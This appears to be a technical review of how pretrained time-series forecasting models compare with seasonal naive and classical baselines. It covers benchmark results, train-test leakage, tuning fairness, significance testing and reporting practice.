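Two recent benchmarks compare leading models with the seasonal naive forecast. fev-bench, by Shchur and colleagues, also includes classical methods and models trained separately on each task. TIME, by Qiao and colleagues, tests 12 pretrained models and covers 50 datasets and 98 forecasting tasks. The table gives MASE skill scores relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

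| Method | fev-bench | TIME |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 33.8% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 30.2% | 33.1% |
| TiRex | 30.0% | 31.7% |
| Toto | 28.2% | 30.2% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 27.2% | 29.7% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 26.5% | 26.7% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 23.7% | – |
| TFT (deep network trained on each task) | 20.5% | – |
| Classical ensemble | 16.4% | – |

All 12 pretrained models in TIME beat the seasonal naive forecast on average. The weakest, the original Moirai, did so by 17 per cent.

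A lead of 30 per cent over this baseline is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose hourly demand is a fixed daily pattern plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The seasonal naive forecast copies yesterday's noise along with the pattern, so its error has a standard deviation of √2·σ. Averaging the same hour over the last K days reduces this to

σ·√(1 + 1/K)

Averaging ten days gives an error 26 per cent lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, and even a perfect forecast of the pattern would lower it by only 29 per cent. On noisy series, a method can therefore get most of the possible improvement just by averaging. Qiao and colleagues observe that pretrained models often forecast a nearly flat line when a series varies a lot, and that such a line can still score well.

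The classical ensemble in fev-bench combines the forecasts of several automatically fitted classical models. It is a harder baseline to beat because it too can smooth out noise. Shchur and colleagues average error ratios geometrically, so the table can also be used to compare the methods with one another. Chronos-2's error was on average 23 per cent lower than the ensemble's, and TiRex's was 16 per cent lower.

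TiRex's lead is a better measure of what pretraining adds than Chronos-2's, because Chronos-2 can also use covariates (additional inputs such as prices and promotions), which TiRex ignores. On the 42 tasks where covariates change over time, Chronos-2's skill in quantile loss was 47.0 per cent with them and 40.9 per cent without. The ensemble failed to finish on four tasks and received the seasonal naive score there, but this made little difference. Its skill would have been about 17 per cent instead of 16.4 if it had done as well on those tasks as on the rest.

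Boosted trees came closer to the pretrained models. CatBoost's error was 9 per cent higher than TiRex's and 4 per cent higher than Chronos-Bolt's, although it had to learn each task from that task's own data. On quantile loss, its skill was 23 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Chronos-Bolt, so the pretrained models' advantage is larger when a user needs a range of likely values.

The ranking of the top models is only partly settled. The bootstrap over tasks separated Chronos-2 from the other models on quantile loss but did not separate TiRex from TimesFM 2.5. Most of the fev-bench researchers worked at Amazon, which also develops Chronos, so TIME is a useful check. Chronos-2 came first there too, though by less than a percentage point. Two of the TIME researchers work at Datadog, whose model came fourth.

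### How test information can reach a pretrained model

A classical model learns only from the series it forecasts, so splitting that series by date is enough to prevent leakage. But a pretrained model's pretraining data may include the test values. Meyer and colleagues traced the datasets behind 22 published models to see how often this could happen.

They found no sign that any developer had accidentally tested a model on its own training data. But one model's training data often served as another's test data, and only 6 per cent of the datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the 22 models. Someone who wants to compare all 22 models fairly therefore has very few public datasets to choose from. The other 94 per cent is not the share of compromised test results for any given model, because it includes every dataset that at least one model has used.

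Overlaps between training and test data are also hard to spot. The training data for Chronos, which several other developers reused, contain solar power output from all US states, measured every five minutes and every hour. GIFT-Eval tests models on solar power in Alabama, at intervals from ten minutes to a week. The developers of TiRex and Toto left the solar data out of training as a precaution, and TiRex's developers noted that it was hard to check whether the two datasets were the same. Other datasets appear under several names or are rescaled.

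Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) state in *TempusBench* that every pretrained model on GIFT-Eval except Moirai 2.0 had test data in its training data. That seems too sweeping, because the developers of TiRex and Toto took precautions against such leakage. The paper also reports that the seasonal naive forecast ranks above five open pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, so leakage has not been enough to lift every pretrained model above a naive forecast.

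Leakage can also be indirect. In early 2020, share prices fell worldwide within a few weeks. A network trained on the German index for that period could learn the shape of the crash and reproduce it when forecasting the American index, even though that index was not in its training data.

Meyer and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer on two versions of a dataset with 484 series and having it forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. The versions differed only in whether seven other stock indices, including the German DAX and the American Dow Jones, ended in December 2019 or December 2020. They trained the transformer ten times on each version. Up to 1 May, the mean absolute error was 217 points without the 2020 data and 190 with it, a reduction of 12 per cent. The transformer with the later data did better in eight of the ten runs. After 1 May, the two versions had almost the same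 average error.

The ten runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 50 points for the reduction, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. The network may have learned the specific course of the 2020 crash, which would be leakage, or only that stock indices sometimes crash, which any forecaster could have known from 2008. Training a third version on data that included an older crash would help distinguish these explanations.

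Meyer and colleagues cite a second experiment, with closely related series, in which a model trained on metro, bus, road and train data forecast metro use in Madrid. Extending the bus, road and train data into the test period lowered the error by 43 per cent. Few test series are so closely related to series in a training collection, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical one. Nobody has measured indirect leakage in the leading pretrained models.

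### Results on new datasets

To limit the effect of direct leakage, fev-bench requires developers to report which tasks overlap with their model's training data. Shchur and colleagues then replace the model's scores on those tasks with Chronos-Bolt's. This affected 28 of the 100 tasks for Moirai 2.0, 10 for TimesFM 2.5, one for TiRex and none for Chronos-2. The ranking did not change when they dropped the overlapping tasks instead, though they left Moirai 2.0 out of this check because including it would have meant dropping too many tasks. The method relies on developers' honesty, because there is no reliable way to tell whether a series was in a model's training data.

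Qiao and colleagues looked for datasets that other benchmarks had rarely or never used, such as ocean currents off Australia, free spaces in Singapore's car parks and US unemployment claims. They chose forecast horizons to suit each application. They also removed nearly constant series and series that a statistical test could not distinguish from pure noise, so their results apply to series with some detectable pattern.

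Newer versions of pretrained models do better than older ones on fresh datasets, which would not be expected if their benchmark scores came mainly from memorised test data. TimesFM's skill rose from 21 per cent in version 1.0 to 28 per cent in version 2.0 and 33 per cent in version 2.5. Moirai's rose from 17 to 30 per cent, although the newer version has only about an eighth of the parameters. Part of TimesFM's improvement may come from longer histories, because version 1.0 received at most 512 past steps and version 2.5 received 4,096. Longer histories do not explain Moirai's improvement, because its history stayed at 4,000 steps.

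Indirect leakage is still possible with new datasets. TIME's Singapore air-quality data end in May 2025, five months before the release of Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, so those models may have learned from other series that cover the same months. TIME also includes no tuned classical method, so its results cannot be used to check whether the 16 per cent lead from fev-bench holds on its data.

*TempusBench* fills that gap with 73 new datasets and 53 forecasting models. Goktas and colleagues tuned every model with adjustable settings, using a validation period before each test period. The table gives the resulting win rates for MASE.

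| Method | Single series | Series with covariates |
|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 75% | 68% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 73% | 65% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 70% | 66% |
| Chronos-2 | 67% | 79% |
| N-BEATS | 53% | 38% |
| LSTM | 50% | 47% |
| ARIMA | 42% | 57% |
| Exponential smoothing | 42% | 46% |
| Seasonal naive | 30% | 32% |
| Lag-Llama | 26% | – |
| Theta | 22% | 4% |
| Sundial | 3% | 2% |

The leading pretrained models again did much better than tuned classical methods. But on single series, 11 pretrained models had lower win rates than ARIMA, and three of those, including Lag-Llama and Sundial, also had lower win rates than the seasonal naive forecast. ARIMA came much closer to the leading models when it could use covariates.

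Some of these results seem to come from faults in the setup. Sundial lost nearly every comparison here, yet its MASE on TIME was 24 per cent below that of the seasonal naive forecast. Theta, which won the M3 competition, did worse here than the seasonal naive forecast. If the software for some methods malfunctioned, the win rates of the others are too high. Win rates also do not measure the size of each win, so they cannot confirm the 16 per cent.

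### How much data does a classical method need to catch up?

A pretrained model should have its greatest advantage when a series is short, because a classical method then has little to learn from. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, looked for the point at which this advantage disappears. They define it as

n* = the smallest n for which (classical error after training on n values) ≤ (pretrained error)

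One study compared the best of six pretrained models, from the Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama families, with the best of four simpler methods on 30 datasets. The simpler methods were the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. The study fitted these four to between 2 and 100 per cent of the training data and gave the pretrained models no further training.

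| Outcome | Datasets | Training values needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model ahead throughout | 16 | – |
| Classical method ahead with at most 5% of the data | 6 | 21 to 6,324 |
| Classical method ahead with 20% or more | 8 | 24 to 22,177 |

The six early cases included exchange rates, weather, wind power and a large set of US economic indicators, and the classical methods kept their lead in all six as the data grew. Their early win on exchange rates is consistent with the resemblance of exchange rates to random walks. In two of the eight late cases, the pretrained model moved ahead again once the classical methods had all the data. With full data, the pretrained model was therefore ahead on 18 datasets and the classical methods on 12.

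Each of the four classical methods, including the seasonal naive forecast, had the lowest error of the four on at least six datasets, so someone who used only one of them would have done worse than the pretrained models more often than these figures suggest.

In the study, a pretrained model was the best choice on the ten datasets with fewer than 700 training values and at least slight seasonality, as long as less than a fifth of the history was available. On six of the ten, that was too little history to fit a classical method. Training the pretrained models further on such short series usually didn't help, and in the worst case it raised the error by 52 per cent.

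Outside this rule, Jerome and Simon could not predict which forecasts would be more accurate. A model that used each dataset's length, seasonality, noise and autocorrelation put 40 per cent of the datasets in the right row of the table, while always guessing "pretrained model ahead throughout" was right for 53 per cent.

The break-even points are rough. Jerome and Simon reduced each dataset to a single series, often an average of 50 or more, and tested it on at most five forecast windows. They also fitted exponential smoothing and ARIMA to no more than the latest 200 values, so on a series with over 10,000 training values, those two methods received the same data at every stage and only XGBoost could improve with more. They limited the season in exponential smoothing and ARIMA to 24 steps, so neither method could represent the 96-step daily cycle of quarter-hourly data.

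These limits favoured the pretrained models, as did any leakage from the well-known datasets in the study. But the pretrained models were also old, which worked against them. Chronos-2, which the study did not include, had an error 10 per cent lower than Chronos-Bolt's on TIME, and an improvement of that size would be enough to reverse some of the classical methods' narrower wins.

### Exponential growth and ignored clues

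Averages over real datasets don't show which patterns a model can handle. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues therefore built SimpleTimeBench from 28 kinds of artificial series with known ideal forecasts (*Foundations without Fundamentals*, 2026). They gave Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto 208 steps of history and had them forecast the next 48.

Chronos-2 handled constants and straight lines well. On straight lines, its error was about 1 per cent of the error from forecasting the historical mean. It did less well on exponential growth, where its error was 63 per cent lower than that of persistence but its forecasts rose in steps only about half as large as the true ones. Forecasts from all three models tended towards the past average, which is sensible for noisy data but wrong for a series that keeps growing.

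On simulated random walks, where persistence is the best possible forecast, Chronos-2's error was only 2 per cent higher than persistence's. Given only the history, the model produced forecasts that stayed close to the last value.

The most surprising failure came when Chronos-2's input included the values it had to forecast. The researchers added a covariate that was an exact copy of the target series, running 48 steps ahead of it, so the copy's last 48 values were the correct forecast. On random walks, using those values would have reduced the error to zero, but Chronos-2's error was still 98 per cent of persistence's.

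The same weakness showed up on real data. Water in the Delaware River takes about 14 hours to travel between two measuring stations, so upstream readings help predict the flow downstream. Adding these readings lowered the MASE of DLinear, a linear forecaster with 840 parameters, by 24 per cent, from 8.82 to 6.69. The MASE of Chronos-2, the pretrained model, fell by only 6 per cent, from 7.16 to 6.74. Chronos-2 was clearly better without the upstream readings, but DLinear matched it when both models used them.

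Chronos-2 can use the same information in another form. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave it a copy of the target as a covariate with known future values, its forecasts were nearly perfect. A user who knows that the water takes 14 hours to come downstream could shift the upstream readings by that much and enter them as known future values. The pretrained model cannot discover the delay itself. Fine-tuning on series with such delays lowered the error by 24 per cent relative to simple baselines, so the architecture does not entirely prevent the model from learning to find them. Fine-tuning on all 28 kinds of series at once brought almost no improvement.

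### Hyndman's objections and the developers' case

Rob Hyndman, a statistician who helped devise MASE, argues in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026) that pretrained forecasters have not yet been shown to make forecasts more accurate in general. He accepts that they change how organisations produce forecasts, because one model can replace the work of building and maintaining many. His main complaint is that developers compare their models with badly tuned classical methods, or leave out the combinations of methods that had proved strongest. He also cites the leakage review by Meyer and colleagues, and argues that classical methods are cheaper, faster and easier to explain.

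The developers' best reply is fev-bench, where Shchur and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are substantially more accurate and faster than the best classical method. Every pretrained model in the main results beat the benchmark's classical ensemble, which is the kind of combination Hyndman asks for. Hyndman's complaint about weak baselines rests on a 2024 paper by Christoph Bergmeir, which predates all five models in the first table. The complaint applies more to the earlier literature than to fev-bench.

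His point about speed also needs qualifying. Chronos-2 took a median of 0.8 seconds to forecast 100 series, compared with 147 seconds for the classical ensemble and 0.5 seconds for the seasonal naive forecast. Chronos-2 needs a graphics processor to run this fast, and a single exponential-smoothing model is much quicker than an ensemble. But a pretrained model may well be the cheaper way for a company with thousands of series to get accurate forecasts.

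The objections about averages and leakage are harder to answer. An average lead of 16 per cent over 100 public tasks is little guide to how well a model will forecast a particular shop's sales, as classical methods' 12 wins in the break-even study illustrate. Shchur and colleagues acknowledge that fev-bench cannot exclude leakage completely. Meyer and colleagues want benchmarks to use only values recorded after every tested model's training data end. Collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist would achieve this, but Shchur and colleagues point out that developers would have to wait months for each result.

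Hyndman advises organisations to test the models on their own data, with a rolling forecast origin. A company's unpublished sales figures are unlikely to be in any training collection, so this avoids direct leakage. Using only the months since a model's release also avoids indirect leakage. The test takes little compute because neither the seasonal naive forecast nor the pretrained model needs training.

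## What must a comparison get right to be fair?

A forecasting method can rank near the top or near the bottom depending only on how researchers score it. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, showed this with 67 months of data, up to July 2026, from their employer, which runs a marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work. They forecast the monthly value of completed work with 24 methods, including classical models, boosted trees, neural networks and six pretrained forecasters, and used the seasonal naive forecast as a reference.

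### One marketplace, two rankings

The company's own forecasting rule takes the value from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent growth. It ranked second of 19 methods at forecasting the market total, and no method was significantly better. But it ranked 23rd of 25 at forecasting 1,887 individual customers, and 19 methods were significantly better.

The two tests also differed in their methods, start dates and error measures, but these differences do not explain the reversal. With the same 19 methods and eight start dates, the rule still ranked second for the total and 17th for individual customers.

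The likely reason is that customers' ups and downs largely cancel out in the total. In a typical month, the total moved by 7 per cent of its average level, compared with 32 per cent for the median customer. A rule that copies last year's value works well on a smooth seasonal series, but for a single customer it also copies last year's random fluctuations.

The table gives the errors for individual customers. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) resembles MASE but uses squared errors.

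| Method | Rank | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAR (recurrent network) | 1 | 0.806 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (pretrained) | 3 | 0.831 |
| IMAPA (classical, for irregular demand) | 5 | 0.838 |
| Three-month weighted average | 7 | 0.850 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 8 | 0.852 |
| Company's rule | 23 | 1.090 |
| Seasonal naive | 24 | 1.100 |

DeepAR had 26 per cent less error than the company's rule, but only 5 per cent less than a weighted average of recent months. Even the 5 per cent is approximate, because DeepAR could not forecast customers with very short histories.

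Islam and Mohammed repeated the test on the M5 retail data with seven simple methods. A rule like the company's ranked first for total sales and last for single products in single stores. Simple rules don't always do better on totals, though, since that is where the leading M5 entries had their largest advantage.

Scoring forecast intervals instead of single values reordered the marketplace ranking again. The researchers built each method's intervals from its own past errors, then scored them on width plus a penalty whenever the true value fell outside. The rank correlation between the single-value and interval results was only 0.39, and 0.02 for customers with intermittent demand. The method with the best single-value forecasts ranked 11th on intervals. This result is less general than the first, because the two rankings mostly agreed on the M5 data, with a correlation of 0.89.

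### Equal tuning and suitable history windows

Every extra setting that researchers try is another chance to find a low error. Suppose eight settings are equally good and their test errors differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The best of the eight will look about 3 per cent better than a typical one. Choosing settings on a separate validation period avoids this bias, but tuning can also bring real improvements, so the baseline should be tuned too. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), minimal tuning raised the skill of regression baselines by 7 to 9 percentage points. This did not change the study's conclusions, but it could have erased a smaller lead.

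The history window is one of the settings to tune. *Multi-Order Wavelet Derivative Transform for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tunes the window for its own model but keeps the baselines at the windows from their original papers or code. It argues that using one fixed window for all models would also be unfair, since DLinear benefits from longer histories than many transformers do. That is true, but it is a reason to tune the window for every model.

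Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, tried 20 combinations of settings for each model, dataset and horizon, with lookback windows from 96 to 720 steps. For models that forecast each series separately, the common default of 96 steps was best in only 11 per cent of cases. With both models tuned, PatchTST's MSE was lower than DLinear's by 9 per cent on traffic and 15 per cent on weather, but by only 2 per cent on electricity, and the two were almost tied on ETTh1.

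Methods given the same number of tuning trials may not be equally well tuned. *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a large forecasting benchmark, limited the search to eight combinations of hyperparameters per method. Eight may be plenty for a linear model with one hyperparameter but far too few for a transformer with ten.

Both sides also need the same inputs, which the M5 benchmark and the leading M5 entries did not have.

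### More than one start date

With a single start date, a method can win because its usual error happens to point in the right direction that week.

In *Do Operators Need Deep Learning to Forecast Shared-Bike Demand Around Metro Stations?*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of hourly bike trips in Shanghai on three separate two-day periods. For the citywide total, an LSTM and a graph network led in the first period, a purpose-built statistical model in the second, and a seasonal ARIMA model in the third. If they had tested only one period, which approach came out ahead would have depended on the period they chose.

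Forecasts that start close together provide less information than the same number of forecasts spaced further apart. Islam and Mohammed started six-month forecasts every three months, so consecutive forecasts overlapped by three months. When they kept only one randomly chosen start date per customer, the gap in average rank needed for significance grew from 0.37 to 0.92 places, though the ranking hardly changed.

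Methods should also have the same chance to learn from recent data. Qiu and colleagues refitted classical methods at each start date but did not retrain the neural networks, because that would have taken too long. If a series changes during the test period, this favours the classical methods.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

The Diebold-Mariano test compares two methods on the same forecasts. For each forecast t, it takes the difference between their losses, such as their squared errors:

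d(t) = L(e₁(t)) − L(e₂(t))

Pairing the losses matters because some days are hard for every method, and taking the difference removes much of that shared difficulty. The test statistic is

DM = √T · d̄ / σ̂

where T is the number of forecasts, d̄ is the average difference and σ̂² estimates the long-run variance of the differences, including their correlation over time. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

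*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) explains that the test requires the differences to have a stable mean, variance and correlation pattern over time. Their correlation must also fade quickly enough, but the errors need not be normally distributed. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that even an ideal forecast k steps ahead can have errors that are correlated over k − 1 steps, so some correlation is expected. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.8 that fades geometrically with distance, 900 forecasts contain only as much information about the average difference as 100 independent ones. Ignoring the correlation would then make the statistic three times too large.

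*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that this problem can be particularly serious with naive baselines. A constant forecast of 2 per cent inflation can be wrong in the same direction for years, so the differences in accuracy between it and another forecast are strongly correlated over time. In the paper's euro-area example, a simple one-lag model was not significantly better than this constant, even at short horizons where the model was more accurate. It can therefore be harder to show that a model beats a poor baseline than a good one. With even stronger correlation, the test can give a significant result when the two forecasts are equally accurate.

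Pooling losses across customers has the opposite effect and can make a tiny advantage statistically significant. Islam and Mohammed had 126 losses to compare for the market total and 66,068 for individual customers. If the average difference is 1 per cent of the standard deviation, the test statistic is 0.11 with 126 independent losses and 2.57 with 66,068, only the second of which is significant. Customers also share the same months, so their errors are not independent. When Islam and Mohammed averaged the differences within each month and tested the 25 monthly averages, all 19 methods remained significantly better than the company's rule.

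### Test forecasts lost to faulty code

Software usually processes test windows in batches to save time. Since Informer, many researchers have copied code that discards the last batch if it is incomplete. Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on ETTh2 with a horizon of 336 steps, which gives 2,545 test windows.

| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST, MSE | DLinear, MSE | FEDformer, MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
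| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.412 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.408 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.392 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.374 |

FEDformer had a slightly lower error than PatchTST when every test window was included. Using a batch size of 512 discarded windows at the end of the test period, and PatchTST's error was then 7 per cent lower than FEDformer's. Those windows were unusually hard, especially for PatchTST, so discarding them helped it most.

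*SparseTSF* (2024) reports that the fault mainly affected results on ETTh1 and ETTh2 and had little effect on other datasets. PatchTST's original code had the fault, so its published forecast errors on those two datasets need some caution.

A simple way to compare methods on the same forecasts is to label each forecast with its start point and score only those that every method made. *Training on the Future* (2026) did this after finding that two programs produced 12,171 and 12,170 windows from the same data.

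Scaling mistakes can do more damage. Islam and Mohammed at first divided the errors of their company's method-selection system by a smaller number than they used for the competing methods, which made the system appear much worse than always using the company's rule. After they corrected this, the system's error was 23.5 per cent lower than the rule's.

### How one large dataset decides an average

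Suppose researchers compare two networks with a baseline on three datasets, each measured in its own units.

| | Baseline | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on dataset 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Error on dataset 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Error on dataset 3 | 100 | 110 | 200 |
| Mean error | 34.3 | 37.5 | 67.5 |
| Skill score against the baseline | 0 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Win rate against the baseline | – | 67% | 67% |

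The baseline beats network A by 8 per cent on mean error, because dataset 3 contributes almost the entire average. Network A wins on skill score, since its error ratios of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.1 have a geometric mean of 0.89. It also wins on two of the three datasets.

Network B shows the weakness of win rates. It still beats the baseline on two datasets, but its error on the third is twice the baseline's, and its skill score is negative.

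The mean error is the right summary if all errors are in the same unit, such as euros lost, and errors of the same size matter equally. If the units differ, the mean has no clear meaning, and the skill score is better. Shchur and colleagues also point out that a model's average win rate changes when other models are added to the benchmark, while the ranking by skill score does not depend on the choice of baseline, except in extreme cases.

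### Noise and shared knowledge in Shanghai

Pang and colleagues used 20 days of data from December 2022 to forecast bike trips around 342 metro stations one hour ahead. Their statistical model starts with each station's usual hourly pattern, moves the patterns of stations with few trips closer to the citywide pattern, and scales the result by recent demand. It has five settings and no trained weights.

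They also estimated how large the error would be if a forecaster knew the true average demand. If trips occur independently at an average rate of μ per hour, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, and a forecast of μ has an expected absolute error of

2·e^(−μ)·μ^(n+1) / n!, where n is μ rounded down.

At a station with an average of 2 trips an hour, forecasting the average has an expected error of 1.08 trips, or 54 per cent of demand. At a station with an average of 20, the expected error is 3.55 trips, or 18 per cent. These figures are a guide rather than a strict minimum, because another forecast can have a lower expected error. With an average of 0.5 trips, for example, the expected error is 0.50 for always forecasting zero and 0.61 for forecasting the average.

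The researchers then compared their model with the published scores of a graph network, using a wider area around each station. The table gives total absolute error as a share of total departures.

| Forecast | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 24% | 17% | 12% |
| Statistical model | 29% | 22% | 18% |
| Seasonal naive | 41% | 32% | 26% |
| Published graph network | 34% | 31% | 31% |

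Counting over longer intervals halved the estimated noise, but the network's error hardly fell, which suggests that the network missed a predictable pattern. At 60 minutes, even the seasonal naive forecast had a lower error than the network. However, Pang and colleagues did not rerun the network, and its scores came from a somewhat different set of stations.

In their own hourly test, the statistical model and an LSTM were almost tied, with mean absolute errors of 1.068 and 1.072 trips. Averaging the two forecasts can show whether they had learned different things. If two unbiased forecasts have errors with the same standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

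σ·√((1 + ρ)/2)

Averaging two forecasts does not reduce the error if their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). The measured correlation was 0.85, for which the formula predicts a reduction of about 4 per cent. The average had a mean absolute error of 1.036, which is 3 per cent lower than that of either forecast alone.

Some of that gain arose because averaging partly corrected the LSTM's bias, not because the LSTM added new information. The LSTM's forecasts added up to only 76 per cent of actual trips, compared with 96 per cent for the statistical model. In a more direct test, the researchers gave a second LSTM the statistical forecast and trained it to predict a correction. Its typical correction was about 4 per cent, and the error fell only from 1.068 to 1.064, so the network added almost no information that the statistical model lacked.

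### Tests that are unfair to the deep model

The Shanghai networks were trained on only 12 to 16 days of data, from a COVID-19 wave in which daily bike use fell by up to three quarters. No model could learn from this data how demand differs between seasons or how it usually behaves around a holiday. The researchers had built the statistical model's structure in, so the model did not have to learn it from the data. The result is useful for an operator with three weeks of records, but it is little evidence of which model would forecast better with three years of records.

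Choosing the baseline after seeing the test results is also unfair. In Islam and Mohammed's study, their company's system chose methods for each customer using only past errors, and its RMSSE was 0.724. Picking the best method each time with hindsight would have lowered that by 25 per cent, to 0.540. A network that loses to "the best of several simple methods" may therefore have lost to a forecast that nobody could have made in advance.

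The choice of datasets can favour either deep models or simple baselines. Abdelmalak and colleagues tested models on six simulated chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, in which the variables strongly influence one another. DLinear, which forecasts each variable separately, had the highest error on five of them. Its errors were 45 to 118 per cent higher than those of Crossformer, a transformer that combines the variables.

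Finally, average errors can hide how a model performs in rare events in time series, as they do when pedestrians have to avoid one another. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) criticises the standard long-horizon benchmarks for defining success as a lower average MSE or MAE. Suppose a grid operator's baseline is off by 10 megawatts in 99 per cent of hours and by 50 in the remaining 1 per cent, when demand peaks. A network is off by 10.3 megawatts in the ordinary hours and by 25 at the peaks. The baseline has the lower MAE, 10.40 against 10.45, but the network halves the error when a shortage is most likely.

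Researchers should define the critical cases in advance, using information available at the time of the forecast, such as a heat warning, and should count false alarms too. If they scored only the hours in which a peak occurred, a model that always predicts a peak would do well.

### What to report

Before claiming that a deep model beats a simple baseline, or that it does not, a paper should report:

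- what it forecasts, at what level (such as customers or the total) and how far ahead
- several simple baselines, chosen before the test, including one that averages out noise
- the inputs, history window, training data and tuning effort for each method, including whether series share parameters, for which Moretti and colleagues offer a standard form
- the start dates, the number of test forecasts and a check that every method made the same ones
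- how many guesses each model had, and how many test cases a trivial rule already solves
- how test information could have reached a model, and whether anyone smoothed the test data
- errors for each dataset, along with the skill score, the bias and an estimate of the noise where possible
- a confidence interval for the difference that allows for correlated errors, so that readers can tell "no gain" from "too few data to see one"
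- separate results for rare cases that matter to the user
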